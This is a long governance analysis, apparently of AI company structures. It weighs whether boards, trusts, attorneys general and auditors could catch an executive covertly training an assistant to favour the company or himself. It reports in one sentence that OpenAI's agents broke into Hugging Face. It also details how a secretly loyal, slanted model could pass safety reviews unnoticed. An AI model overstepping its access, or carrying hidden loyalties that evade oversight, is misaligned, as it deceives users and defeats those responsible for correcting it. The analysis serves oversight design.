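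In other accounts, the power to block appears indirect. The loops post reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The post suggests that this gives the trust time to act through its directors. Libnanews likewise says the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not run the business or set its strategy. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* says this advice covers major decisions about AI risks and effects on society.

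Retraining Claude to defend Anthropic in answers about a lawsuit would not transfer a model or a share, so neither of these examples of required notice would cover it. Amodei might not consider it a major decision that called for advice, and if he wanted to keep it secret, he would have a strong reason not to treat it as one. Trustees also lack the legal right to inspect company records that directors have.

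The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold trust seats, although Liddell's is an inference in the loops post. Because no founder sits on the committee, it is a sensible place for employees to send reports about a founder. But two directors cannot outvote the rest of a seven-member board, so the committee's value depends on what staff must show it and whether it can delay a release on its own.

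Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on a different committee, the one for nominations and corporate governance. The rule on independent nominating committees would otherwise have kept her off it. Like SpaceX, Anthropic is exempt from that rule as a controlled company, in its case because the trust elects most of the board, and KSL reports that it is using the exemption to seat her. From that position she can influence who fills the founders' remaining seat, but she cannot choose the trust's directors. A governance committee also commonly advises on the board's own procedures.

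Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say over releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model. Frazier told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has given executives the leading role. Under the versions in force from October 2024 until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough to continue training or release a model. They had to tell the board and the trust their decision before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The board approved changes to the policy itself after consulting the trust.

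Two co-founders have held the officer's job, first McCandlish and then, since 2024, Kaplan. A founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, and both men also have votes in Founder LLC. But under those versions of the policy, two founders could approve a release without an outsider's consent. Their review also concerned weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, so a model could pass every check while favoring Anthropic in answers about a lawsuit.

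Claude's constitution is the text that comes closest to banning hidden loyalties, but it describes how Claude should behave and gives no director or trustee a duty to check that it does. When Anthropic announced the third version of its scaling policy in February 2026, it set a goal of keeping central records of its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders. Such a search could catch a covert order if it covered senior executives and the results went to someone outside their control.

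### The law of public-benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a form that OpenAI's business now also uses. Its stated public purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of Claude's users, among others, with the company's public-benefit purpose and shareholders' returns. If somebody asked the board to approve slanting Claude's answers about a lawsuit, the directors would have to consider the harm to users as well as any saving to shareholders. Courts would defer heavily to them, however, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision by informed directors with no personal interest in the matter, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The law also gives users no right to sue over how the directors struck that balance.

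Shareholders can bring that suit if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. KSL reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. One wealthy investor could meet it, but almost none could meet SpaceX's 3% minimum.

A shareholder could also bring an ordinary claim of disloyalty on the company's behalf if an executive secretly used Claude for his own benefit. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for such a claim.

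Shareholders would find it harder to learn of a covert order than to meet the threshold for suing. A balancing claim challenges directors' decisions, and directors can't have made a decision about an order they never heard of. The law requires a public-benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. It does not require an outside audit, and the company could describe its safety research at length without mentioning whose interests the model serves.

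Public-benefit status is easier to drop than it used to be. Until 2020, Delaware required two thirds of the votes. Now a company can drop the status under the ordinary rules for changing a charter, in which the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding votes approves it, unless the company's charter requires more. At Anthropic, the Class F share could supply the shareholder majority by itself, but the three founder-elected directors would need at least one trust-elected director to agree to form a board majority.

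xAI shows what can happen without a separate body in the way. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company, which Musk had set up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, had ended that status by May 2024. The public learned of it more than a year later. Musk controlled xAI, and as a private company it did not have to tell outsiders. Anthropic would have to disclose a proposed charter change to its public shareholders before they voted.

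Keeping its public-benefit status might not have prevented xAI's later Grok episodes, because a duty that applies to directors does little to stop a prompt edit made several levels below them.

### How independent is the trust?

On paper, the trust is the strongest restraint on a chief executive among the companies discussed so far. Its trustees earn nothing from a higher share price. They can replace a majority of the board without asking Amodei or his co-founders, and the directors they choose can dismiss him. The Class F share has not taken that power away. An engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty and reported it to a trust-elected director could hope that the director would have the authority to act and no obvious reason to protect whoever gave the order.

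There is no public record of the trust using this authority against Anthropic's leaders. The Straits Times points to several costly choices by the company, including limits on access to its Mythos Preview model and a decision not to build image and video generators. These choices are evidence that the company will give up some revenue, but they are weak evidence of the trust's influence, since the founders may have wanted the same things. A dispute in which the trustees opposed Amodei and prevailed would be a better test, though any such dispute may have stayed private.

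Anthropic declined to comment on both Reuters reports about its structure. It defends the structure in the filing, describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and the trust as an independent body that helps keep the company's goals in balance. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the company also warns investors that their interests may differ from those of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders.

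After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was answering people who feared sudden chaos at a supplier, and the trust did not yet elect most of the board. It now elects a majority, so directors could dismiss Amodei abruptly if they found proof of a covert order, but they would know that the company had once assured its backers this would not happen.

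## Nonprofit control: OpenAI

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the entire board of the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt a model's release. Formally, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

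### What the Foundation controls

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed that a new for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. When the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, the business became a public-benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

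According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the other 47%. The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which only it holds, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps that stock, and it can also remove them.

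Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their own shares to reach two thirds, so Microsoft could block the attempt by itself. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors could punish a few directors but not take over the board.

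The company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create new stock with the right to vote on directors, to change its mission, or to sell itself. Altman therefore could not obtain high-vote shares like Musk's unless the Foundation agreed. Under the agreement, however, the Foundation's board may choose to give up the Foundation's Class N stock.

Outsiders know these terms mainly from the agreements and OpenAI's summaries, because the company has not yet published a prospectus, as SpaceX and Anthropic have. It announced a confidential filing on June 8, 2026, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising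 Continues* (2026) put the expected listing in the first half of that year. A listing could bring new share classes. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter change that materially reduces its Class N rights, so the state should learn of any such change in advance.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

The table combines the Foundation's published list of directors with the appointments OpenAI made in July and September 2026, on the assumption that nobody has left since.

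| Directors | Foundation board | Company board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Non-voting observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Non-voting observer | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Members |
| Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Bret Taylor, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | No |

All nine of the company's directors are also Foundation directors, and Taylor chairs both boards. Three of the committee's five members serve on both boards.

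The overlap between the two boards limits the Foundation's power of removal. By default, five of the company's nine directors could dismiss Altman. If they refused, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors, but the same nine people would vote again, joined only by Kolter and Christiano. If the nine split four to five against dismissal, those two could join the four to form a majority of six out of eleven. Before Christiano arrived, the same split would have produced a five-to-five tie, and the motion would have failed. If only three company directors favored dismissal, the motion would get at most five of eleven votes and fail.

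Christiano is also better equipped than most directors to recognize a suspicious training run. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI with human intentions and helped develop a widely used post-training method. The OpenAI Foundation said he would remain a technical adviser at a federal center that evaluates AI models, but would recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

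His appointment fits the commitment in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors would not serve on the company's board. California's wording refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to give up a company seat. California's attorney general may well accept a newcomer instead. Someone who has never owed a duty to the company's shareholders might even be more independent than a director who had just left its board.

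Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* claims that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. This claim is harder to verify because neither board publishes its votes.

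### What the safety committee can stop

OpenAI (2024) announced its first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include him. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the new committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Kolter, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

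The 2025 agreements keep the committee inside the Foundation. California's agreement makes it responsible for overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The reach of these powers depends on the stage at which someone tries to use them.

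| Stage | What the published terms give the committee |
|---|---|
| Training | Oversight of safety practices; perhaps a veto through the approval right |
| Use inside the company | No explicit mention, though "deployment" might include it |
| Release | Explicit power to halt |
| New system prompt for a released model | No explicit mention, though the committee might call for a "mitigation measure" |

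The uncertainty about training comes from the phrase "up to and including halting the release". A company lawyer could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can do. The committee could answer that it also oversees development, and that an approval right means little if the company can finish training a dangerous model without approval. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and either might settle the question.

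Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI also has not publicly explained what counts as "safety and security". A loyalty that led ChatGPT to help an executive sabotage a rival would surely qualify. Slanted answers about a lawsuit against OpenAI might not, since Altman could describe them as a product decision. If the committee took up the matter, its members would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They could not consider the money the slant might save shareholders. The company's directors must follow the same rule on safety and security issues, whereas Anthropic's directors must always balance their public purpose against shareholders' returns.

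As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive all the information its directors regularly get, along with anything more they receive about safety and security. But if Altman ordered a slant in a model's answers and told none of the directors, Kolter would not learn of it from this information.

The Foundation also has a right of access, which could be more useful. The company must give it reasonable access, free of charge, to the research, models and employees it needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for the training data and for engineers to search it, although those engineers would still work for Altman.

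Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In May, Taylor testified in Musk's suit against OpenAI that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's authority. Still, five part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to check a large dataset, or even to know which one to request.

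Kolter testified in the same trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. This is sworn evidence that people outside OpenAI's management have slowed its releases, and the public record contains nothing comparable for Anthropic's trust. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or why, and a delay that management resisted would be a harder test of the committee's power.

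### From the advisory group to the committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or stop the release. OpenAI also said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would approve the criteria for launching models.

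Altman has authority over everyone in this process except the committee. If someone told the committee that the advisory group had noticed a secret loyalty in a model and that Altman had dismissed the concern, the committee could overrule him.

As at Anthropic, a secretly loyal model might pass the review without anyone cheating. The framework covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, so the advisory group could truthfully send the committee a clean assessment.

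Internal use matters too, because staff could use a secretly loyal model to help train its successors before its public release. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version that mostly covers models released outside the company. SB 53 exposes OpenAI to penalties for violating this second framework, so the document with clearer legal force covers less internal use.

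OpenAI restricted training and internal use in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training, after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a longer hold on a large training run that resumed on August 28. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, says a new alignment evaluation can block a model before staff use it.

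Neither OpenAI document mentions the Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the committee's role before the attack, if any, is unknown. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The committee has no documented role in that decision either. OpenAI's managers can evidently stop a training run when they want to, but there is no public example of the committee making them do so.

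### What the attorneys general can enforce

The two attorneys general can act without owning shares or getting the directors' permission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. If the Foundation's directors knew that Altman had made ChatGPT secretly loyal to himself and did not remove him, either attorney general could argue in court that they had breached their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

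California can also enforce its written agreement with OpenAI. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give notice before any material change to the safety committee's authority. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale of control or a new mission.

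None of these provisions requires OpenAI to report a training decision. An executive could attend four meetings a year, answer every question accurately, and never mention that ChatGPT favors the company in answers about a lawsuit. The agreement also doesn't let an attorney general halt a training run directly. The state would have to go to court or persuade the Foundation to act, and users would keep receiving the slanted answers in the meantime.

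The attorney general's office could be more useful once someone inside OpenAI reports a concern. SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the office, and a standing agreement lets it ask OpenAI's leaders about what it learns. Not every attorney general will want to question them, but Altman has no power to remove one who does.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They had the legal power to remove him, but they gave employees and investors no examples of what he had concealed.

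In a podcast interview the following May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had told the board a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that when Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one.

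OpenAI soon reversed the dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. D'Angelo is the only one of the four who still serves.

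The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused Altman's dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions against the evidence.

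In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and had sent it to the independent directors in a form that would disappear. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not verified some of it with the people involved.

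The directors had a right to information, but they often did not know what to ask for. Toner could demand proof of three approvals because Altman had claimed them in front of her, but nobody prompted her to ask about ChatGPT's release date. The most detailed complaints reached the board only because two of Altman's senior subordinates secretly gathered them, and a board would probably learn of a covert order in much the same way.

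The directors' power to remove Altman lasted only as long as the staff and Microsoft tolerated it. An OpenAI board with stronger evidence might still be able to remove him. In 2023, the directors asked employees to accept a vague accusation against a popular leader. Directors who could show the staff a dataset built to make ChatGPT secretly loyal to Altman might have most of the company on their side. The 700 employees who revolted in 2023 could also have refused an order to build such a dataset. But their revolt was public and concerned something they all knew about, so it gives little indication of what three engineers would do if they received the order in private.

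### Profit pressure after the restructuring

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) treats Altman's return as a sign of a wider problem. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to drop the company's safety rules. A shareholder with 50 shares might give up $500 to keep the rules, but 50 shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so the shareholder sells. Directors who expect this may drop the rules themselves to keep the bidder away. They may also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

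The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The chapter argues that this doesn't address the power of "superstakeholders", the hard-to-replace employees and big technology partners with large stakes in an AI company's future profits. At OpenAI in 2023, ordinary shareholders could not vote out the board, but Microsoft and the staff could threaten to move the company's work elsewhere.

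The agreements OpenAI reached later in 2025 deal well with the problem Hart and Zingales described. No bidder can buy the company without the Foundation's written approval. The charter forbids directors to consider profit in decisions about safety and security, so they cannot cite a duty to maximize it.

The agreements do much less about superstakeholders. They contain no provision for a staff walkout or for a supplier that takes the chief executive's side. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, above which profits had gone to the nonprofit. Mint reported that OpenAI was planning in June 2026 to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times the valuation in the sale that the 2023 dismissal endangered. Employees who own shares therefore have more to lose than in 2023 if directors remove a successful chief executive.

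Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. Its 26% share was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed over caution. If the exposure of a secret loyalty cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. It therefore has good reason to prevent a covert order, but once one has been carried out, it also has a reason to fix the model without telling anyone.

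Amoral drift would explain only some kinds of covert orders. It predicts pressure for orders that raise profits, such as defending OpenAI in answers about a lawsuit. Employees with valuable shares have much less reason to tolerate a model that serves Altman's private interests at the company's expense. The evidence from 2023 also has other explanations, since many employees may have trusted Altman or been angry at directors who would not explain themselves.

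OpenAI says the Foundation's stake is an advantage because it gives the charity more to spend as the company grows. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's structure the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". It says that having the same people on both boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

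OpenAI's claim is defensible if it refers to formal powers, since Anthropic's trust does not choose the whole board. The overlap between OpenAI's boards also helps, because nine Foundation directors hear regularly about the business and have a director's right to its records, which Anthropic's trustees lack. But if the chief executive ordered covert model behavior, those nine would be investigating someone they work with on both boards, and perhaps their own failure to notice what he had done.

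## What directors and trustees can find out

OpenAI's directors may inspect nearly any company record, but that right helps only a director who knows which record to request. Directors and trustees also receive some reports without asking, such as a quarterly summary of safety tests. They can also rely on checks by people independent of management, such as the outside accountants who audit the company's books.

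Suppose the chief executive has had the assistant trained to favor the company in answers about the former employees' lawsuit. A director who asks whether the assistant is even-handed will probably hear that it is, because everyone who could answer works for the person who gave the order. The quarterly summary will cover cyberattacks and biological weapons as usual, and management has no reason to add a line about the lawsuit. Questions and routine reports work well for mistakes management is willing to admit but badly for an order it conceals, since management supplies the answers and writes the reports. An independent examiner may also miss the slant, but the chief executive doesn't choose what the examiner reads or edit what the examiner tells the directors.

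An employee's report can also reach the board against management's wishes, for example through the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires. But directors can't count on getting a report, because somebody has to understand the order and decide to take the risk of reporting it.

### Who may inspect the records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Finding out whether an executive has secretly altered the main product should easily qualify. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, where the company must show that the purpose is improper. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but Texas gives directors a similar right.

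A director's right to inspect company records covers only records that exist, so it won't reveal an order that two people agreed on only in conversation. A director who requests the data from a particular training run needs a reason to pick that run and an expert to interpret the data. The request will also pass through the company's staff, so the chief executive may learn of the director's suspicion before the director sees any records.

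Shareholders have a much narrower right to inspect company records. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), Delaware courts had gradually let shareholders see emails and text messages as well as formal documents such as board minutes. The legislature reversed much of that on March 25, 2025, as Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains. Shareholders can now demand a fixed list of records, which includes the charter, minutes and materials from board meetings, and annual financial statements. According to JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*, the list also includes the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their outside ties, and a shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought with reasonable particularity.

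The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If a company lacks some of the listed records, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The court can also order additional records if the shareholder has a compelling need for them and they are essential to the shareholder's purpose.

Most of the listed records cover what the directors received and decided, so they would not reveal an order that the chief executive kept from the board. A shareholder might get the executive's messages under the exception for a compelling need, but that need would be easiest to establish after someone else had exposed the order. These limits on the records are a bigger obstacle than getting permission to inspect them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) cites two later rulings as evidence that a "proper purpose" is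 still easy to show.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware law also gives directors a reason to look for misconduct. In its 1996 *Caremark* decision, the Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's compliance with the law. They must also respond to signs of possible misconduct, which courts call red flags, as Cadwalader explains. A director who does neither can be personally liable to the company.

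For years shareholders almost never won suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived these claims. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received test results showing the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and no routine for discussing the subject. The board minutes, which the shareholder had obtained under section 220, recorded no such discussion. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

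In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, management decided when to report to the board about the aircraft and what to include, and its reports dealt mainly with production and the effect on the business. The court let the claims against the directors proceed, and the parties later settled for $237.5 million. The case suggests that a board may not be monitoring at all if it only receives what management chooses to send.

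The McDonald's litigation extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives below the board. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment. The court reasoned in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that a board gets timely information only if the officers who run the company day to day pass it on. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that the officers' duty depends more on context than the directors' does. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, while other officers usually answer for their own areas. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the ruling as a clarification of earlier law, which many lawyers had already read this way.

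This ruling may be the most useful of these decisions against a covert order. Suppose the head of post-training is an officer and learns that the chief executive wants the lawsuit answers slanted. The officer's duty to report this up the chain would normally mean telling the chief executive, but the chief executive already knows, so the officer would have to go to the board. Staying silent would also put the officer at legal risk. An engineer who is not an officer has no such duty.

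The duty still does little to expose a hidden act. Each of these cases began after an outbreak, a crash or complaints from staff had made the problem public. Slanted answers about one lawsuit cause no recall, and users may never notice them. Courts also require evidence of bad faith, which is hard to find. Goodwin (2023) reports that in March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, even though the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had been alerted to red flags. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023) explains that criticism of how the directors responded was not enough to show bad faith.

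An AI company's board could probably meet this standard without ever asking whom the model favors. If a committee reviews dangerous capabilities every quarter, the board has a reporting system. A shareholder could argue that honest answers are as critical to an AI assistant as food safety is to Blue Bell's ice cream, which seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it. The 2025 amendments make such a claim harder to win, because a judge can now consider the whole of any document the shareholder quotes, and one agenda item on "model behavior" might be enough to defeat it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, this change could help companies in disputes over whether a monitoring system existed.

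### Why trustees need a contract

Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so section 220 does not give them a director's right to its records. At most, the trust could use a shareholder's narrower right. The trust can elect directors, who have the broader right, but those directors owe the company confidentiality, and without an agreement they may not know how much they can tell the trustees. A trustee deciding whether to replace a director may therefore depend on what that director is willing to disclose.

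The OpenAI Foundation would have the same problem if it relied on its shares alone. It avoids much of the problem because a contract gives it access to the company's research, models and employees, and because it has an observer at the company's board meetings. Anthropic's known duty to notify its trust covers only certain events, such as the transfer of a capable model, and does not let the trustees look into anything else.

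To help trustees uncover a covert order, a contract would have to name training data, scoring criteria and system prompts among the records the company must hand over. It would also have to set a deadline and let the trustees bring their own experts. Otherwise the company could offer a meeting instead of the data, or have an engineer who reports to the chief executive explain the data to them.

### How auditors check the accounts

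Financial reporting has faced a similar problem for much longer, because the executives who prepare the accounts can profit from falsifying them. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The company pays the auditor, but the chief executive has no authority to hire or dismiss it.

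The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers with a significant role in those controls. Knowingly making a false certification under the act's criminal provision can bring up to ten years in prison, or 20 if done willfully. Officers may not mislead the auditor. A company that changes auditors must announce the change within four business days and describe certain disagreements with the former auditor.

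The auditor can check some of management's claims against outside sources. If the accounts show $50 million in a bank, the auditor can ask the bank. Suppliers and customers, whom the chief executive does not control, also keep their own records of payments. Auditors still miss frauds, but a dishonest executive has to deceive people outside the company as well as inside it.

When a company adds 2,000 slanted conversations to a model's training data, no outside party holds a matching record, as a bank does for a payment. Accountants also have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but there is no agreed test for whether a model's answer about a lawsuit is fair. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that existing tests are weak evidence outside the situations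 they cover. An auditor of training would therefore have to rely more on the company's own records of how it changed the model.

### An audit trail for training

The first requirement is a complete record of changes to training data, scoring criteria and system prompts. Nobody should be able to alter this record without leaving a trace, and it should identify the versions used in each training run and released product. A company could store each dataset's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone edits the data. An examiner could then confirm that the model's training used the recorded data and not a second set kept elsewhere.

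Each change also needs the names of the people who requested and approved it. Without names, an engineer can say that the request came "from leadership" and an executive can deny having made it. The approvers could also certify periodically that they know of no undisclosed instruction favoring the company or its leaders. A false certificate would be a clear ground for dismissal, and possibly for a lawsuit, even if the slant itself broke no law.

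Somebody then has to read the record. Suppose a company makes *N* = 10,000 changes in a year, of which *k* = 20 belong to a covert order. An examiner who reads *n* of them at random will come across at least one with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

The probability of finding at least one of the 20 is about 18% with 100 readings and about 64% with 500. The examiner would do far better by first searching for changes that mention the company, its executives, its rivals or its litigation. If that search returned 400 changes, including all 20, the probability of finding at least one by reading 100 of the 400 at random would be above 99%. It would still be about 93% if the examiner recognized only half of the suspicious changes. These numbers are illustrative, and an executive who knew the search terms could try to avoid them. Still, the numbers suggest that a small team with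 full access to a good record could find what a large team reading at random might miss.

The chief executive must not be able to dismiss the examiner. An independent board committee or a nonprofit parent could appoint the examiner, and the company could publicly announce any dismissal, as it does for an auditor. This works less well at a company like SpaceX, where the chief executive can remove the directors on the committee. There, the examiner would need a duty to report to someone outside the company, such as a regulator.

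Some researchers have tried to define how demanding such a check should be. AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework has four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited review to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A covert order from a chief executive is deception by the company, so detecting it in principle requires the highest level.

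### The evaluators that companies let in

Outside reviews of AI companies have mostly depended on the companies' cooperation. METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic was serious, but all of its nonpublic evidence came from the company: existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly describes the purpose of outside assessments as confirming claims about safety or adding evidence to them. If a company makes no claim about whom its model favors, this kind of assessment has no claim to confirm on that point.

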